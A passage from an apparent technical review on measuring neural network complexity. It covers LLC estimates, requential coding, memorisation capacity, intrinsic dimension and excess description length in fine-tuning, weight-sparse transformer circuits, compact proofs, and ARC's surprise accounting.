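- Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of a fixed size the pattern was irregular, probably because the weights themselves changed in size.
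- When they removed random attention heads and retrained the models for 1,000 steps, the loss curves were too ragged to compare with the LLC.

The LLC estimates, which are sensitive to their settings, all used the same β and the same pull towards the trained weights. But the step size of the random walk ranged from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and the walk took half as many steps for models with a billion parameters or more. Because of these differences, an estimate for one model provides little information about a model of a different size. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics processor.

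The experiment also cannot test the formula's absolute values. Since λ is at most half the number of weights, the formula (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) gives at most half a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5. With an estimated LLC of 500 and 6.9 billion weights, it gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit. The procedure's coarsest rounding, to three values, already counts as two bits. The formula is meant for small tolerances and omits constants, so the experiment is evidence only that the estimated LLC and the required precision rise together within a training run.

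### Compressed sizes from requential coding

Rounding describes each weight separately, even if the network has learned little. Qiu and colleagues instead used requential coding to measure the length of the message needed to reproduce a model's training. They trained transformers with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens each from three sources: web text, web text split into single characters, and greyscale pictures read pixel by pixel.

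The best quantisation methods reach about four bits per weight with little loss in performance, so a model of this size would take up 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes. The requential code was shorter for all three sources, and much shorter for the characters and the pictures. It used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code, which was longer than the raw weights at 32 bits each. The 50-megabyte estimate favours quantisation, since it assumes that rounding to four bits causes no loss in performance. But quantisation works on any trained model, whereas the requential code describes a student trained for the purpose.

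The reported lengths are upper bounds on the average message length, and the random choices in the code could make an actual message longer. For a model with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues estimate that this variation stays below one per cent of the total in 99 per cent of cases.

The length of the code also depended on the size of the model. When the number of training tokens was 20 times the number of parameters, which is close to the best ratio for a given amount of computation, the code took roughly one bit per parameter. The number of bits per parameter fell as a power of the model's size, so the total length grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

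At a fixed loss, the total code length fell as model size increased. On web text, the largest model, with a billion parameters, reached the smallest model's final loss with a much shorter code, despite having many times more weights. A larger model needs fewer examples to reach a given loss, so the teacher has to correct it at fewer steps. Averaging the predictions of two, four or eight models also shortened the code needed to reach a single model's final loss, although the group contained up to eight times as many weights.

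These results do not establish that larger models have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because every length is only an upper limit on it. Decoding a larger model also takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues consider it plausible that using large models to encode small models' training data could compress the small models further. The advantage of larger models may therefore come partly from the extra computation their codes use.

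The code length also depends on the kind of data. Qiu and colleagues trained models for a single pass over five billion tokens of random symbols, trivially repeating symbols, pictures or text. Both kinds of symbols gave very short codes, pictures gave a much longer one, and text gave the longest. The prequential code, however, had similar lengths for random symbols, pictures and text, because it includes the entropy of the data.

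### Guarantees for new text

A short code also limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Qiu and colleagues used a bound from earlier work for models that predict one token at a time. If L is the length of the model's code in bits and D is the number of training tokens, the complexity per token is C ≈ L ln 2 / D. With 99 per cent probability, the average loss on new data is at most

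training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where V is the number of different tokens and Σ depends on how much the loss varies. The bound applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model, which gives every token at least a small probability.

For example, C is 0.035 for a model trained on web text with 20 training tokens per parameter and one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and leaving out the term with Σ, the gap between training loss and loss on new text is at most 0.64 nats per token. At four bits per parameter the limit is 2.03 nats, so the guarantee depends mostly on the shorter code. For comparison, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 10.8 nats.

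In the grokking experiments, a bound of this type gave no useful limit because the compressed networks had far more bits than training examples. Here there are about 20 tokens for every bit. The guaranteed loss on new text, for models trained on two billion tokens of text split into characters, fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 to 247 million parameters. Guessing gives 4.56 nats. If the code length per parameter keeps falling as a power of model size, the guaranteed gap will shrink to zero for very large models. That extrapolation is based on models with at most about a billion parameters. The guarantee also covers only the average loss on text from the same source, so it doesn't limit the loss on unusual requests.

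Repeating data weakens the guarantee. When a model was trained for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its code grew faster than the loss fell. The bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose slowly, consistent with the gradual overfitting one would expect.

### How much a model can memorise

The requential code for random symbols was short because the model was trained on each symbol only once and had no pattern to learn. A model can memorise random strings if it is trained on the same ones many times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used this to measure how many bits a model can store.

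They trained transformers of the GPT-2 type on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704. A model that has learned nothing about a string needs all 704 bits to encode it, and one that has memorised it perfectly needs almost none. The memorised amount is the difference between the size of the data set and its code length under the trained model:

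memorised bits = N × 64 × log₂ 2,048 − Σ −log₂ p(x), summed over the N strings x.

Since the strings have nothing in common, all of this must be memorisation.

Each model memorised data sets in full if they were small enough. As the data sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With 16-bit weights, the ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 across sixteen combinations of depth and width. An eight-layer model with 6.86 million parameters could memorise about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Using 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

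Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may miss the best solution, so their figures are lower limits on what the weights could store. Other tasks give different figures. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about two bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter for its small transformers. That figure, too, is only the largest amount the models stored on the data sets tried. If it applied to the modulo-113 network of Nanda and colleagues, the network's 227,000 weights could hold about 178,000 bits, nearly seven times what is needed to store the answers to its training pairs. Lack of room to memorise would then not explain why the network learned the rule.

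The figures per parameter measure different things:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | What the bits describe |
|---|---|---|
| Good quantisation | about 4 | each weight, rounded |
| Requential code, 20 tokens per parameter | about 1, less for larger models | a student trained on text or pictures |
| Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 | stored random content |
| Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.8 | stored random content |
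| Random labels, small transformers | 0.8 | stored random labels |

A model that has stored 3.5 random bits per parameter cannot be described in fewer bits than that, because the shorter description would compress random data. A model of similar design trained on text can be described in about one bit per parameter. The complexity of a trained network therefore depends on its data as well as its capacity, even when all its weights were trained.

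### Memorised text and general knowledge

With ordinary text, a model can give a sentence a high probability because it has seen that sentence or because it knows the language. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model that stands for general knowledge. The unintended memorisation of a text x is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference already saves. In their estimate this comes to

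max(0, log₂ (p_trained(x) / p_reference(x))).

If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode under the reference model and 150 under the trained one, 50 bits count as unintended memorisation. If it takes 210 bits under the trained model, the count is zero. Any other bits the trained model saves on the sentence count as generalisation. Under this definition, a model that correctly completes 2¹⁰⁰ = 1267650600228229401496703205376 need not have memorised the line, since a good reference model could work out the answer too.

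The experiments used 64-token sequences of web text, with all duplicates removed. One reference was a model of the same size trained on the entire collection, and another was the model, possibly much larger, that compressed the test text best. Measured against the second reference, unintended memorisation first rose with the size of the training set and later fell. The test loss got worse as the data approached the model's capacity and began to improve only when the data exceeded it, at roughly 100,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that has run out of capacity has to store what different texts have in common. They describe this change as the start of "grokking", although it appears when comparing training sets of different sizes, and Power and colleagues used the word for a delay within one training run.

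When a large model is trained on enough text, its loss on an average text barely indicates whether that text was in the training set. Morris and colleagues tested how well loss distinguishes training texts from new ones, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million sequences and 0.55 after training on 171 million. If the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at this size, the model had room for about 300 bits per sequence in the first case and 33 in the second. With a large enough training set, the models also completed training texts no more often than new ones, so a successful completion was no longer evidence that a model had memorised the text.

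These are averages over text without duplicates. A model could still memorise a passage word for word if it appears thousands of times on the web. If the reference model has also memorised the passage, the method classes it as general knowledge. "Generalisation" here therefore means what the reference model can also predict, whether or not it follows from a rule.

### Changing a model with few numbers

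Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller data set for a particular task. It can change all of the model's weights, but it often doesn't need to. To measure how many independent changes a task requires, Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed the intrinsic dimension in 2018. One starts from the weights θ₀ and permits only changes of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a short list of k trainable numbers and P is a fixed matrix that spreads them over all the weights, usually chosen at random. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k that reaches a given level of performance.

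Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this to fine-tuning in 2021. Urdshals and colleagues recount that 200 trained numbers were enough to bring RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. At 32 bits each, these numbers take 6,400 bits, while the model's weights take 10.7 billion. A receiver who already has the model can generate P from a short seed, so the 6,400 bits, the seed and a short program describe the whole change to the weights.

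A model that reaches 90 per cent of full performance has made less than 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing. If full fine-tuning gives 90 per cent accuracy on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, 90 per cent of that performance is 81 per cent accuracy. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the improvement is 31 points instead of 40. The result still encouraged the use of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Urdshals and colleagues note that the relation between the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning and the effective dimension of the pretrained model is unclear. A small k describes only the change from the starting weights, which can themselves be arbitrarily complex.

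### Excess description length

The intrinsic dimension counts trainable numbers, but not how much the examples taught the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on the answer y to the input x. Fine-tuning starts at θ₀, sees n examples in turn, and after any further passes over them ends at θ\*. The excess description length is

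EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L_test(θ\*), summed over i = 1, …, n.

The sum is the prequential code length of the answers, which adds up the model's loss on each answer before it trains on that answer. L_test(θ\*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source. EDL is therefore the total amount by which the model's losses during training exceeded the finished model's average loss.

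Suppose fine-tuning on 500 questions, each with four equally likely options, lowers a model's loss from two bits per answer, the level of random guessing, to 0.2 bits. If the loss stays at two bits for the first ten examples and then drops to 0.2, the EDL is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If it instead falls in a straight line over 400 examples, the EDL is about 360 bits. Accuracy before and after fine-tuning is the same in both cases, but in the second the model had to learn about twenty times as much from the examples.

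The prequential estimate of epiplexity also subtracts the finished model's loss, but on the training data. Suppose a model memorises 500 random four-way answers over many passes and its test loss stays at two bits. The prequential estimate is then 1,000 bits, while the EDL is zero. EDL therefore measures only learning that carries over to new examples. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average EDL can't be negative as long as no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Overfitting breaks this condition, and EDL can then fall below zero.

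Like the earlier estimate, EDL isn't the length of a message that a receiver could decode. It also depends on the training algorithm. In the example with 18 bits, a lower learning rate might spread the drop over 100 examples and raise the EDL to 180 bits, even though the model started with the same ability. Donoway and colleagues accept this as a real difference between algorithms and advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons.

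### Five toy models

Donoway and colleagues use five simplified cases to show how EDL behaves. In one, the answers are random, and EDL is zero as long as the model stays well calibrated. Real networks that memorise random answers often become confidently wrong about new ones, which would make EDL negative.

Another case concerns how much a learner can learn from a single example. If the learner considers m possible rules equally likely and the example fits only one of them, the example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the answer is only yes or no. With 1,024 rules, of which one predicts "yes" for some input, the answer "yes" identifies the rule and supplies ten bits. But the learner expected that answer with a probability of only 1/1,024, so it also takes ten bits to encode. The far more likely "no" supplies about 0.001 bits, and the average over both answers is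 about 0.01. This average is the mutual information between answer and rule. It can never exceed the entropy of the answer, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it can greatly exceed it. Although one unlikely answer can supply many bits, identifying one of 1,024 equally likely rules from yes-or-no answers takes at least ten examples on average.

If a rule applies to only one per cent of inputs and lowers the loss on those by one bit, it lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. EDL can therefore be low even when the loss on rare inputs has fallen a lot, which matters if those inputs are important.

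In the fourth case, a task consists of many separate concepts, and the model needs examples of every one before it can generalise fully. If examples are drawn at random from 100 equally common concepts, it takes about 519 on average to cover them all, because most later draws repeat concepts already covered. The test loss stays high early on, while many concepts are missing. When nearly all of them have been covered, the loss drops and EDL grows faster. After that, more examples add little.

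In the last case, a model may have to learn the form of an answer, such as writing "The answer is 12" where it would otherwise write "12". It learns the form within a few examples, which produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability that a model already has but does not show, or it can teach a new one. Accuracy before and after can be the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues propose to tell them apart by how EDL changes with the number of examples:

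| | Eliciting an ability | Teaching an ability |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as data increase | falls throughout | rises at first |
| Total EDL relative to the improvement | small | large |
| EDL per trainable parameter at which small adapters fall behind | about 0.01 to 0.1 bits | above 1 bit |

The rise in the second column corresponds to the toy model with many concepts, where early examples help little until more are added. When a model already has the ability, the first few examples establish the task, and later ones add less and less.

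The figures in the last row come from experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview from a companion paper. They used arithmetic and reasoning tasks to fine-tune Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, as well as a model trained on simple children's stories. The patterns in the table held across these models and tasks, and EDL fell to almost zero when they shuffled the answers.

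In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained a model on a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before training it on the target task. The target task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the model the related skill themselves, they knew that the second stage drew on an existing ability. This is better evidence than a correlation across tasks, because the tasks might also differ in difficulty, though the preview gives only a summary of the results.

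The thresholds per parameter are harder to interpret. If an adapter fell behind full fine-tuning only because it ran out of capacity, the threshold should be about the same number of bits per parameter in both cases. Yet adapters that elicit an ability fall behind at a hundredth as many bits per parameter, or fewer. Something else must limit these adapters, such as whether the few permitted changes can reach the right part of the network. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the thresholds open.

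### Why a small update can be enough

These results are consistent with very complex behaviour after fine-tuning. Let m be a description of the pretrained model, u the update and b the behaviour after the update. Applying the update and running the model produces b, so

K(b | m) ≤ K(u | m) + c.

For the RoBERTa example, the right-hand side is about 6,400 bits plus the seed and a constant. This limits only the information the receiver still needs once it has the model. Without the model, the description of b may have to include much of what pretraining put into the weights, because the 200 numbers alone cannot encode a knowledge of English.

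A simplified example shows how changing one number can have a large effect. Suppose a pretrained model has learned from the web to continue a question with a joke, another question, or a careful solution, and it gives the careful solution a probability of 0.1 per cent. Adding 13.8 to the log-odds of the careful solution raises its probability to 99.9 per cent. Adding anything above 12 would raise it to over 99 per cent, so the number needs little precision. The solution may involve long chains of calculation, but the update contains none of them. If the model had no way to find the solution, changing this number would not help, and fine-tuning would have to build the missing computation.

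Prompts have the same effect without changing any weights. An instruction of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes at most 312 bits, and it can switch a model from continuing a text to translating it. The translation depends on vocabulary and grammar that the instruction doesn't contain.

A small update is limited evidence about the mechanism, because the pretrained network may already hold a complete procedure that the update activates, or it may hold parts that the update combines for the first time. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction and doesn't reveal how the model achieves it. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires examining the computation inside the network before and after fine-tuning.

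## Dissecting models: circuit size and explanation length

To examine the computation inside a network, researchers disable some of its parts and test whether it still performs a task. If it does, the task didn't depend on those parts. The researchers repeat this until any further removal harms performance. The remaining parts form a circuit, and its size measures how much of the network the task needs.

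The result depends on how the researchers neutralise a part. Setting a unit's output to zero can do damage even if the unit carries no information. If its output is always close to 5, for example, later layers have adjusted to that constant. Mean ablation avoids this by fixing the unit at its average output, so it no longer varies with the input. A stricter method, used in causal scrubbing, replaces the unit's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input.

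### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each unit is connected to nearly all the units it could be. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections while training transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

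They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. Gao and colleagues searched for the circuit behind each task in three steps:

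1. They gave every node a switch, controlled by an adjustable number. A node that is off stays at its average output over the training text.
2. They trained these numbers, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node that stayed on. A switch jumps from off to on and so has no useful gradient, which is why they substituted the gradient of a smooth curve.
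3. They searched for the number of nodes at which the task loss was 0.15. If the loss is in nats, this means a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. The ratio was roughly the same for other target losses. In the reverse test, the researchers neutralised only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

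Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. The procedure removes nodes, and in a dense model every connection between two remaining nodes counts as an edge, however weak. Twenty neurons that each read from the same twenty channels add 400 edges. Gao and colleagues note that removing edges directly would be better, which could shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

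Setting more of a model's weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, made its circuits smaller but also made it worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

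### Two circuits taken apart

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps. First, two neurons in an early layer process the opening quotation mark. One outputs a positive value for either kind of mark, and the other outputs a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.

The second step takes place in an attention head, which compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and copies information from the position whose key matches best. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant and the key is the first neuron's value, so the head finds the opening mark wherever it is. It then copies the second neuron's value, whose sign determines which closing mark to use. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

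Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. This explanation predicts that the model will wrongly close a very long nested list with a single bracket, because the average becomes diluted. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in both the complete model and dense models of similar ability.

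The size of the bracket circuit depends on how much detail it includes. The researchers' simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels in their explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts they left out have another 1,217. The researchers removed some of these parts by hand because they seemed redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. The four edges therefore describe the algorithm as a person would summarise it, but the network uses more than that to carry it out.

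### From edges to bits

A sender can describe a circuit in a message by stating which edges it contains and then giving the weight of each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network has a million candidate edges and that each weight takes 8 bits. Identifying 100 of the edges takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose 100 from a million, which is about 1,470 bits. The weights take another 800, for a total of about 2,270 bits. For 1,600 edges, the two parts take about 17,200 and 12,800 bits, or 30,000 in all. A circuit with 16 times as many edges therefore takes only about 13 times as many bits, because the order in which the sender lists the edges doesn't matter, and this saves more bits per edge when the list is long.

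The nine edges for closing a string take about 230 bits in the same encoding. These totals exclude the constants that replace the neutralised nodes.

The totals also depend on what the receiver knows about the network. If the receiver already knows which 1,000 of the million weights are non-zero, identifying 100 of them takes about 460 bits instead of 1,470. But first describing the positions of those 1,000 weights takes about 11.4 bits each, more than the 8 bits for each value. Each doubling of the network's total size adds about one bit per non-zero weight. So when Gao and colleagues widened a model and its circuits lost edges, each remaining edge took slightly more bits to identify.

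### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A pruning procedure finds a small circuit, but it may miss the smallest. Suppose a network receives one of four inputs and outputs yes if at least one hidden unit is active. Unit P is active for inputs 1 and 2, Q for 3 and 4, R for 2 and 3, S only for 1, and T only for 4. With all five units, the network outputs yes for every input. If pruning removes P and Q first, it stops at R, S and T, because removing any of these would change an output. But P and Q alone would give the same outputs with two units instead of three.

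Finding the fewest units that cover all inputs is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a solution that exceeds the minimum by a factor noticeably smaller than the natural logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that logarithm is about 14, nearly as large as the difference between sparse and dense models. This is a worst case, and real networks may be much easier. Still, every published circuit size is an upper limit on the smallest possible size, just as a compressed file's size is an upper limit on how far the file can be compressed.

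The search also usually covers only a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits guaranteed to agree with the model over a continuous region of inputs, and defines several kinds of minimality for these circuits. In tests on vision models, the circuits were considerably more robust than those from standard methods.

### Proof length

A circuit's size is weak evidence of how well the circuit explains the network's performance. One way to test an explanation is to derive a performance guarantee from it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks answered 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

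A proof of this accuracy could run the network on every input. A shorter proof uses knowledge of the mechanism. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates. Because the head's output is a weighted average, Gross and colleagues showed that a network is right on a mixed sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases to check is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴.

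Each proof consists of a general argument and a record of the calculations for one network's weights. The argument is short by comparison, so the researchers measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations. Proof length therefore measures computing time, unlike the description lengths in bits. They measure a proof's accuracy by how close its guaranteed figure is to the true one. "Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers one would still have to observe to describe the network's behaviour fully.

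| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Three different numbers at most | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Further shortcuts | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without separating averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. The last two proofs are equally long, but one gives twice the guarantee because it uses more knowledge of the mechanism, namely that some parts of the network hardly vary with certain inputs. It separates each such part into an average and a small remainder, and assumes the worst case only for the remainder.

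The main obstacle is that a proof must assume the worst case. Three matrices determine how much attention each number receives, and their product is very close to a simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the errors remained small in practice. But the proof had to allow for them all adding up, which made its guarantee useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

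*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks that had learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A more detailed explanation of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee at the same proof length.

The 2026 paper tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity of several layers as a combination of a few features from one learned list. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts all other features as error. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total on average, so the proof guarantees nothing about the full model. The method does give a meaningful guarantee for a single layer.

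### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks, because a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a weaker kind of argument, the heuristic explanation, which assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. It gives a best estimate, which can be wrong, instead of a guarantee. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

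ARC scores such explanations by adding two quantities, both in bits. The first is the surprise of the explanation, meaning the number of coincidences in the network that the explanation relies on. The second is the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once the explanation is known.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves have seven gates each and receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

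| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also: the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also: every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing that the output comes from an OR gate reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits per input. The complete explanation is that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE. This explanation relies on 23 features of the circuit, each of which a random circuit would have with probability 1/2.

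The behaviour itself takes only a few bits to describe, since "always TRUE" is enough. The 23 bits measure how much one has to notice about this circuit to see why it behaves that way. In this system, a lookup table counts as a good explanation only if no shorter one is available.

The figure also depends on which random circuits are used for comparison. If nine gates in ten were normally ORs, noticing an OR at the end would take 0.15 bits instead of one. Trained networks have no obvious standard of comparison. In a later overview of its research, ARC suggests encoding a network's structure through forms of compression related to sophistication, but admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

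### Counting features and weight components

Many researchers describe a network's activity in terms of features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. One can judge a dictionary by the length of the message needed to encode the activations with it. The message contains the dictionary and, for every input, the active features, their strengths and a correction for the remaining error.

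In an invented example, a layer has 768 activations, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, 32 of them active at a time, it takes about 330 bits to identify the active features and 256 to give their strengths, for a total of 586 bits plus the correction. A dictionary with 64 times as many features might need only 20 at a time, or about 499 bits. But the larger dictionary takes 6.3 billion more bits to send, so it reduces the total only after about 73 million inputs. This trade-off is general. Allowing a larger error also shortens the message for each input, but a larger dictionary can do so without losing accuracy.

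This criterion applies to a layer's activations, not to the computation that produces them. Parameter decomposition addresses that computation by splitting up the weights. Two versions appeared in 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. Gao and colleagues summarise both as expressing the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which should matter for any given input. The length to minimise is the length of the components in use, and accuracy is how well they reproduce the full network's output.

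For example, if each component of a 512 × 128 weight matrix covers a single direction, describing each component takes 640 numbers. An exact decomposition generally requires at least 128 components, or 81,920 numbers, which is more than the 65,536 in the matrix itself. But if five components are enough for a particular input, its explanation involves only 3,200 numbers, plus 28 bits to identify the five. Using fewer components would make the explanation shorter but less accurate. This kind of method can therefore make every answer easy to explain without making the network as a whole simpler.

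### How deep a feature lies

Features themselves can be simple or complex. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured this for 10,000 features in ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. They tested after each block of layers how well a linear formula could predict the feature's final value z from the activations at that point. The complexity of the feature is

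K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(f_ℓ → z),

where n is the number of blocks and I(f_ℓ → z) is the information about z that the linear formula can extract after block ℓ. If perfect prediction counts as 1 and there are four blocks, a feature that is readable from the first block onwards has a complexity of 0, and one that becomes readable only after the last has a complexity of 0.75. The measure reflects how many stages of computation a feature needs, so it is closer to logical depth than to description length.

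Colours such as those of sky and grass were among the simplest features, and whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Simple features mostly passed unchanged through the residual connections, while complex ones formed gradually over many blocks. The more complex a feature was, the later in training it tended to become readable, with a correlation of about 0.5.

By the end of training, but not after the first epoch, the features that most influenced the network's decisions were mostly simple. Average complexity fell during training among the most influential one per cent of features, although the average over all features rose and then levelled off. Important features also became available in earlier and earlier layers, which Fel and colleagues compare to sediment settling. They studied only one network. A linear formula can also miss information that a layer holds in another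 form. The researchers acknowledge that this probably happens early in training, so part of the fall in complexity may reflect a change of format rather than a shorter computation.

### Large mechanisms for simple tasks

The circuits researchers find in ordinary language models are often far larger than the tasks seem to require. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work in which circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

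Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are easier to read. To build one, researchers replace part of the model with a dictionary of features that can act across several layers, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. In one example, one of Anthropic's Claude models adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, although a program could do this with a single addition operation. One path estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes the last digit, 5.

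Such a graph applies to only one prompt because, according to Gao and colleagues, the connections between features are too noisy when calculated for all inputs at once. The graphs also don't fully explain why an attention head attends to one position and not another. The length of a single graph is therefore a poor measure of the length of the whole mechanism, which would have to include the dictionary and a rule that covers all prompts.

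These mechanisms may be large. Unnecessary steps raise the loss only slightly or not at all, so training may not remove them. Or the mechanisms may be compact, and only look large because neurons, edges and features are the wrong units for describing them. The 227,000 weights of the network that adds modulo 113 seemed impenetrable until Nanda and colleagues described them in terms of waves.

The crosscoder experiments are good evidence that vocabulary matters, because the network stayed the same and only the dictionary changed. With an ordinary crosscoder, keeping just the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10 per cent of the performance achieved with the full set of features. With a new crosscoder trained with a penalty on all but the strongest feature, the figure was 63 per cent. A stronger penalty concentrated the features further but made the dictionary a less accurate description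 of the network.

The comparison of sparse and dense models is weaker evidence. It shows that a small mechanism for closing strings can exist, but the dense model may use a larger one. To look for a connection, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a dense one, along with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was smaller in a second task. The dense model evidently represents the type of mark in a form that the bridge can reach, but this doesn't establish that the rest of its circuit is as small as the sparse model's.

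Other results suggest that some of the complexity is real. The networks of Gross and colleagues have one layer and one attention head and perform a task that can be written in one line of code. Even so, the researchers found no efficient way to verify the part that copies the chosen number, which they attribute partly to not understanding how it works. Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models specifically to be easy to read, but in the harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other purposes. A circuit may be large partly because it shares its components with thousands of other behaviours, and a test on a single task doesn't reveal this sharing.

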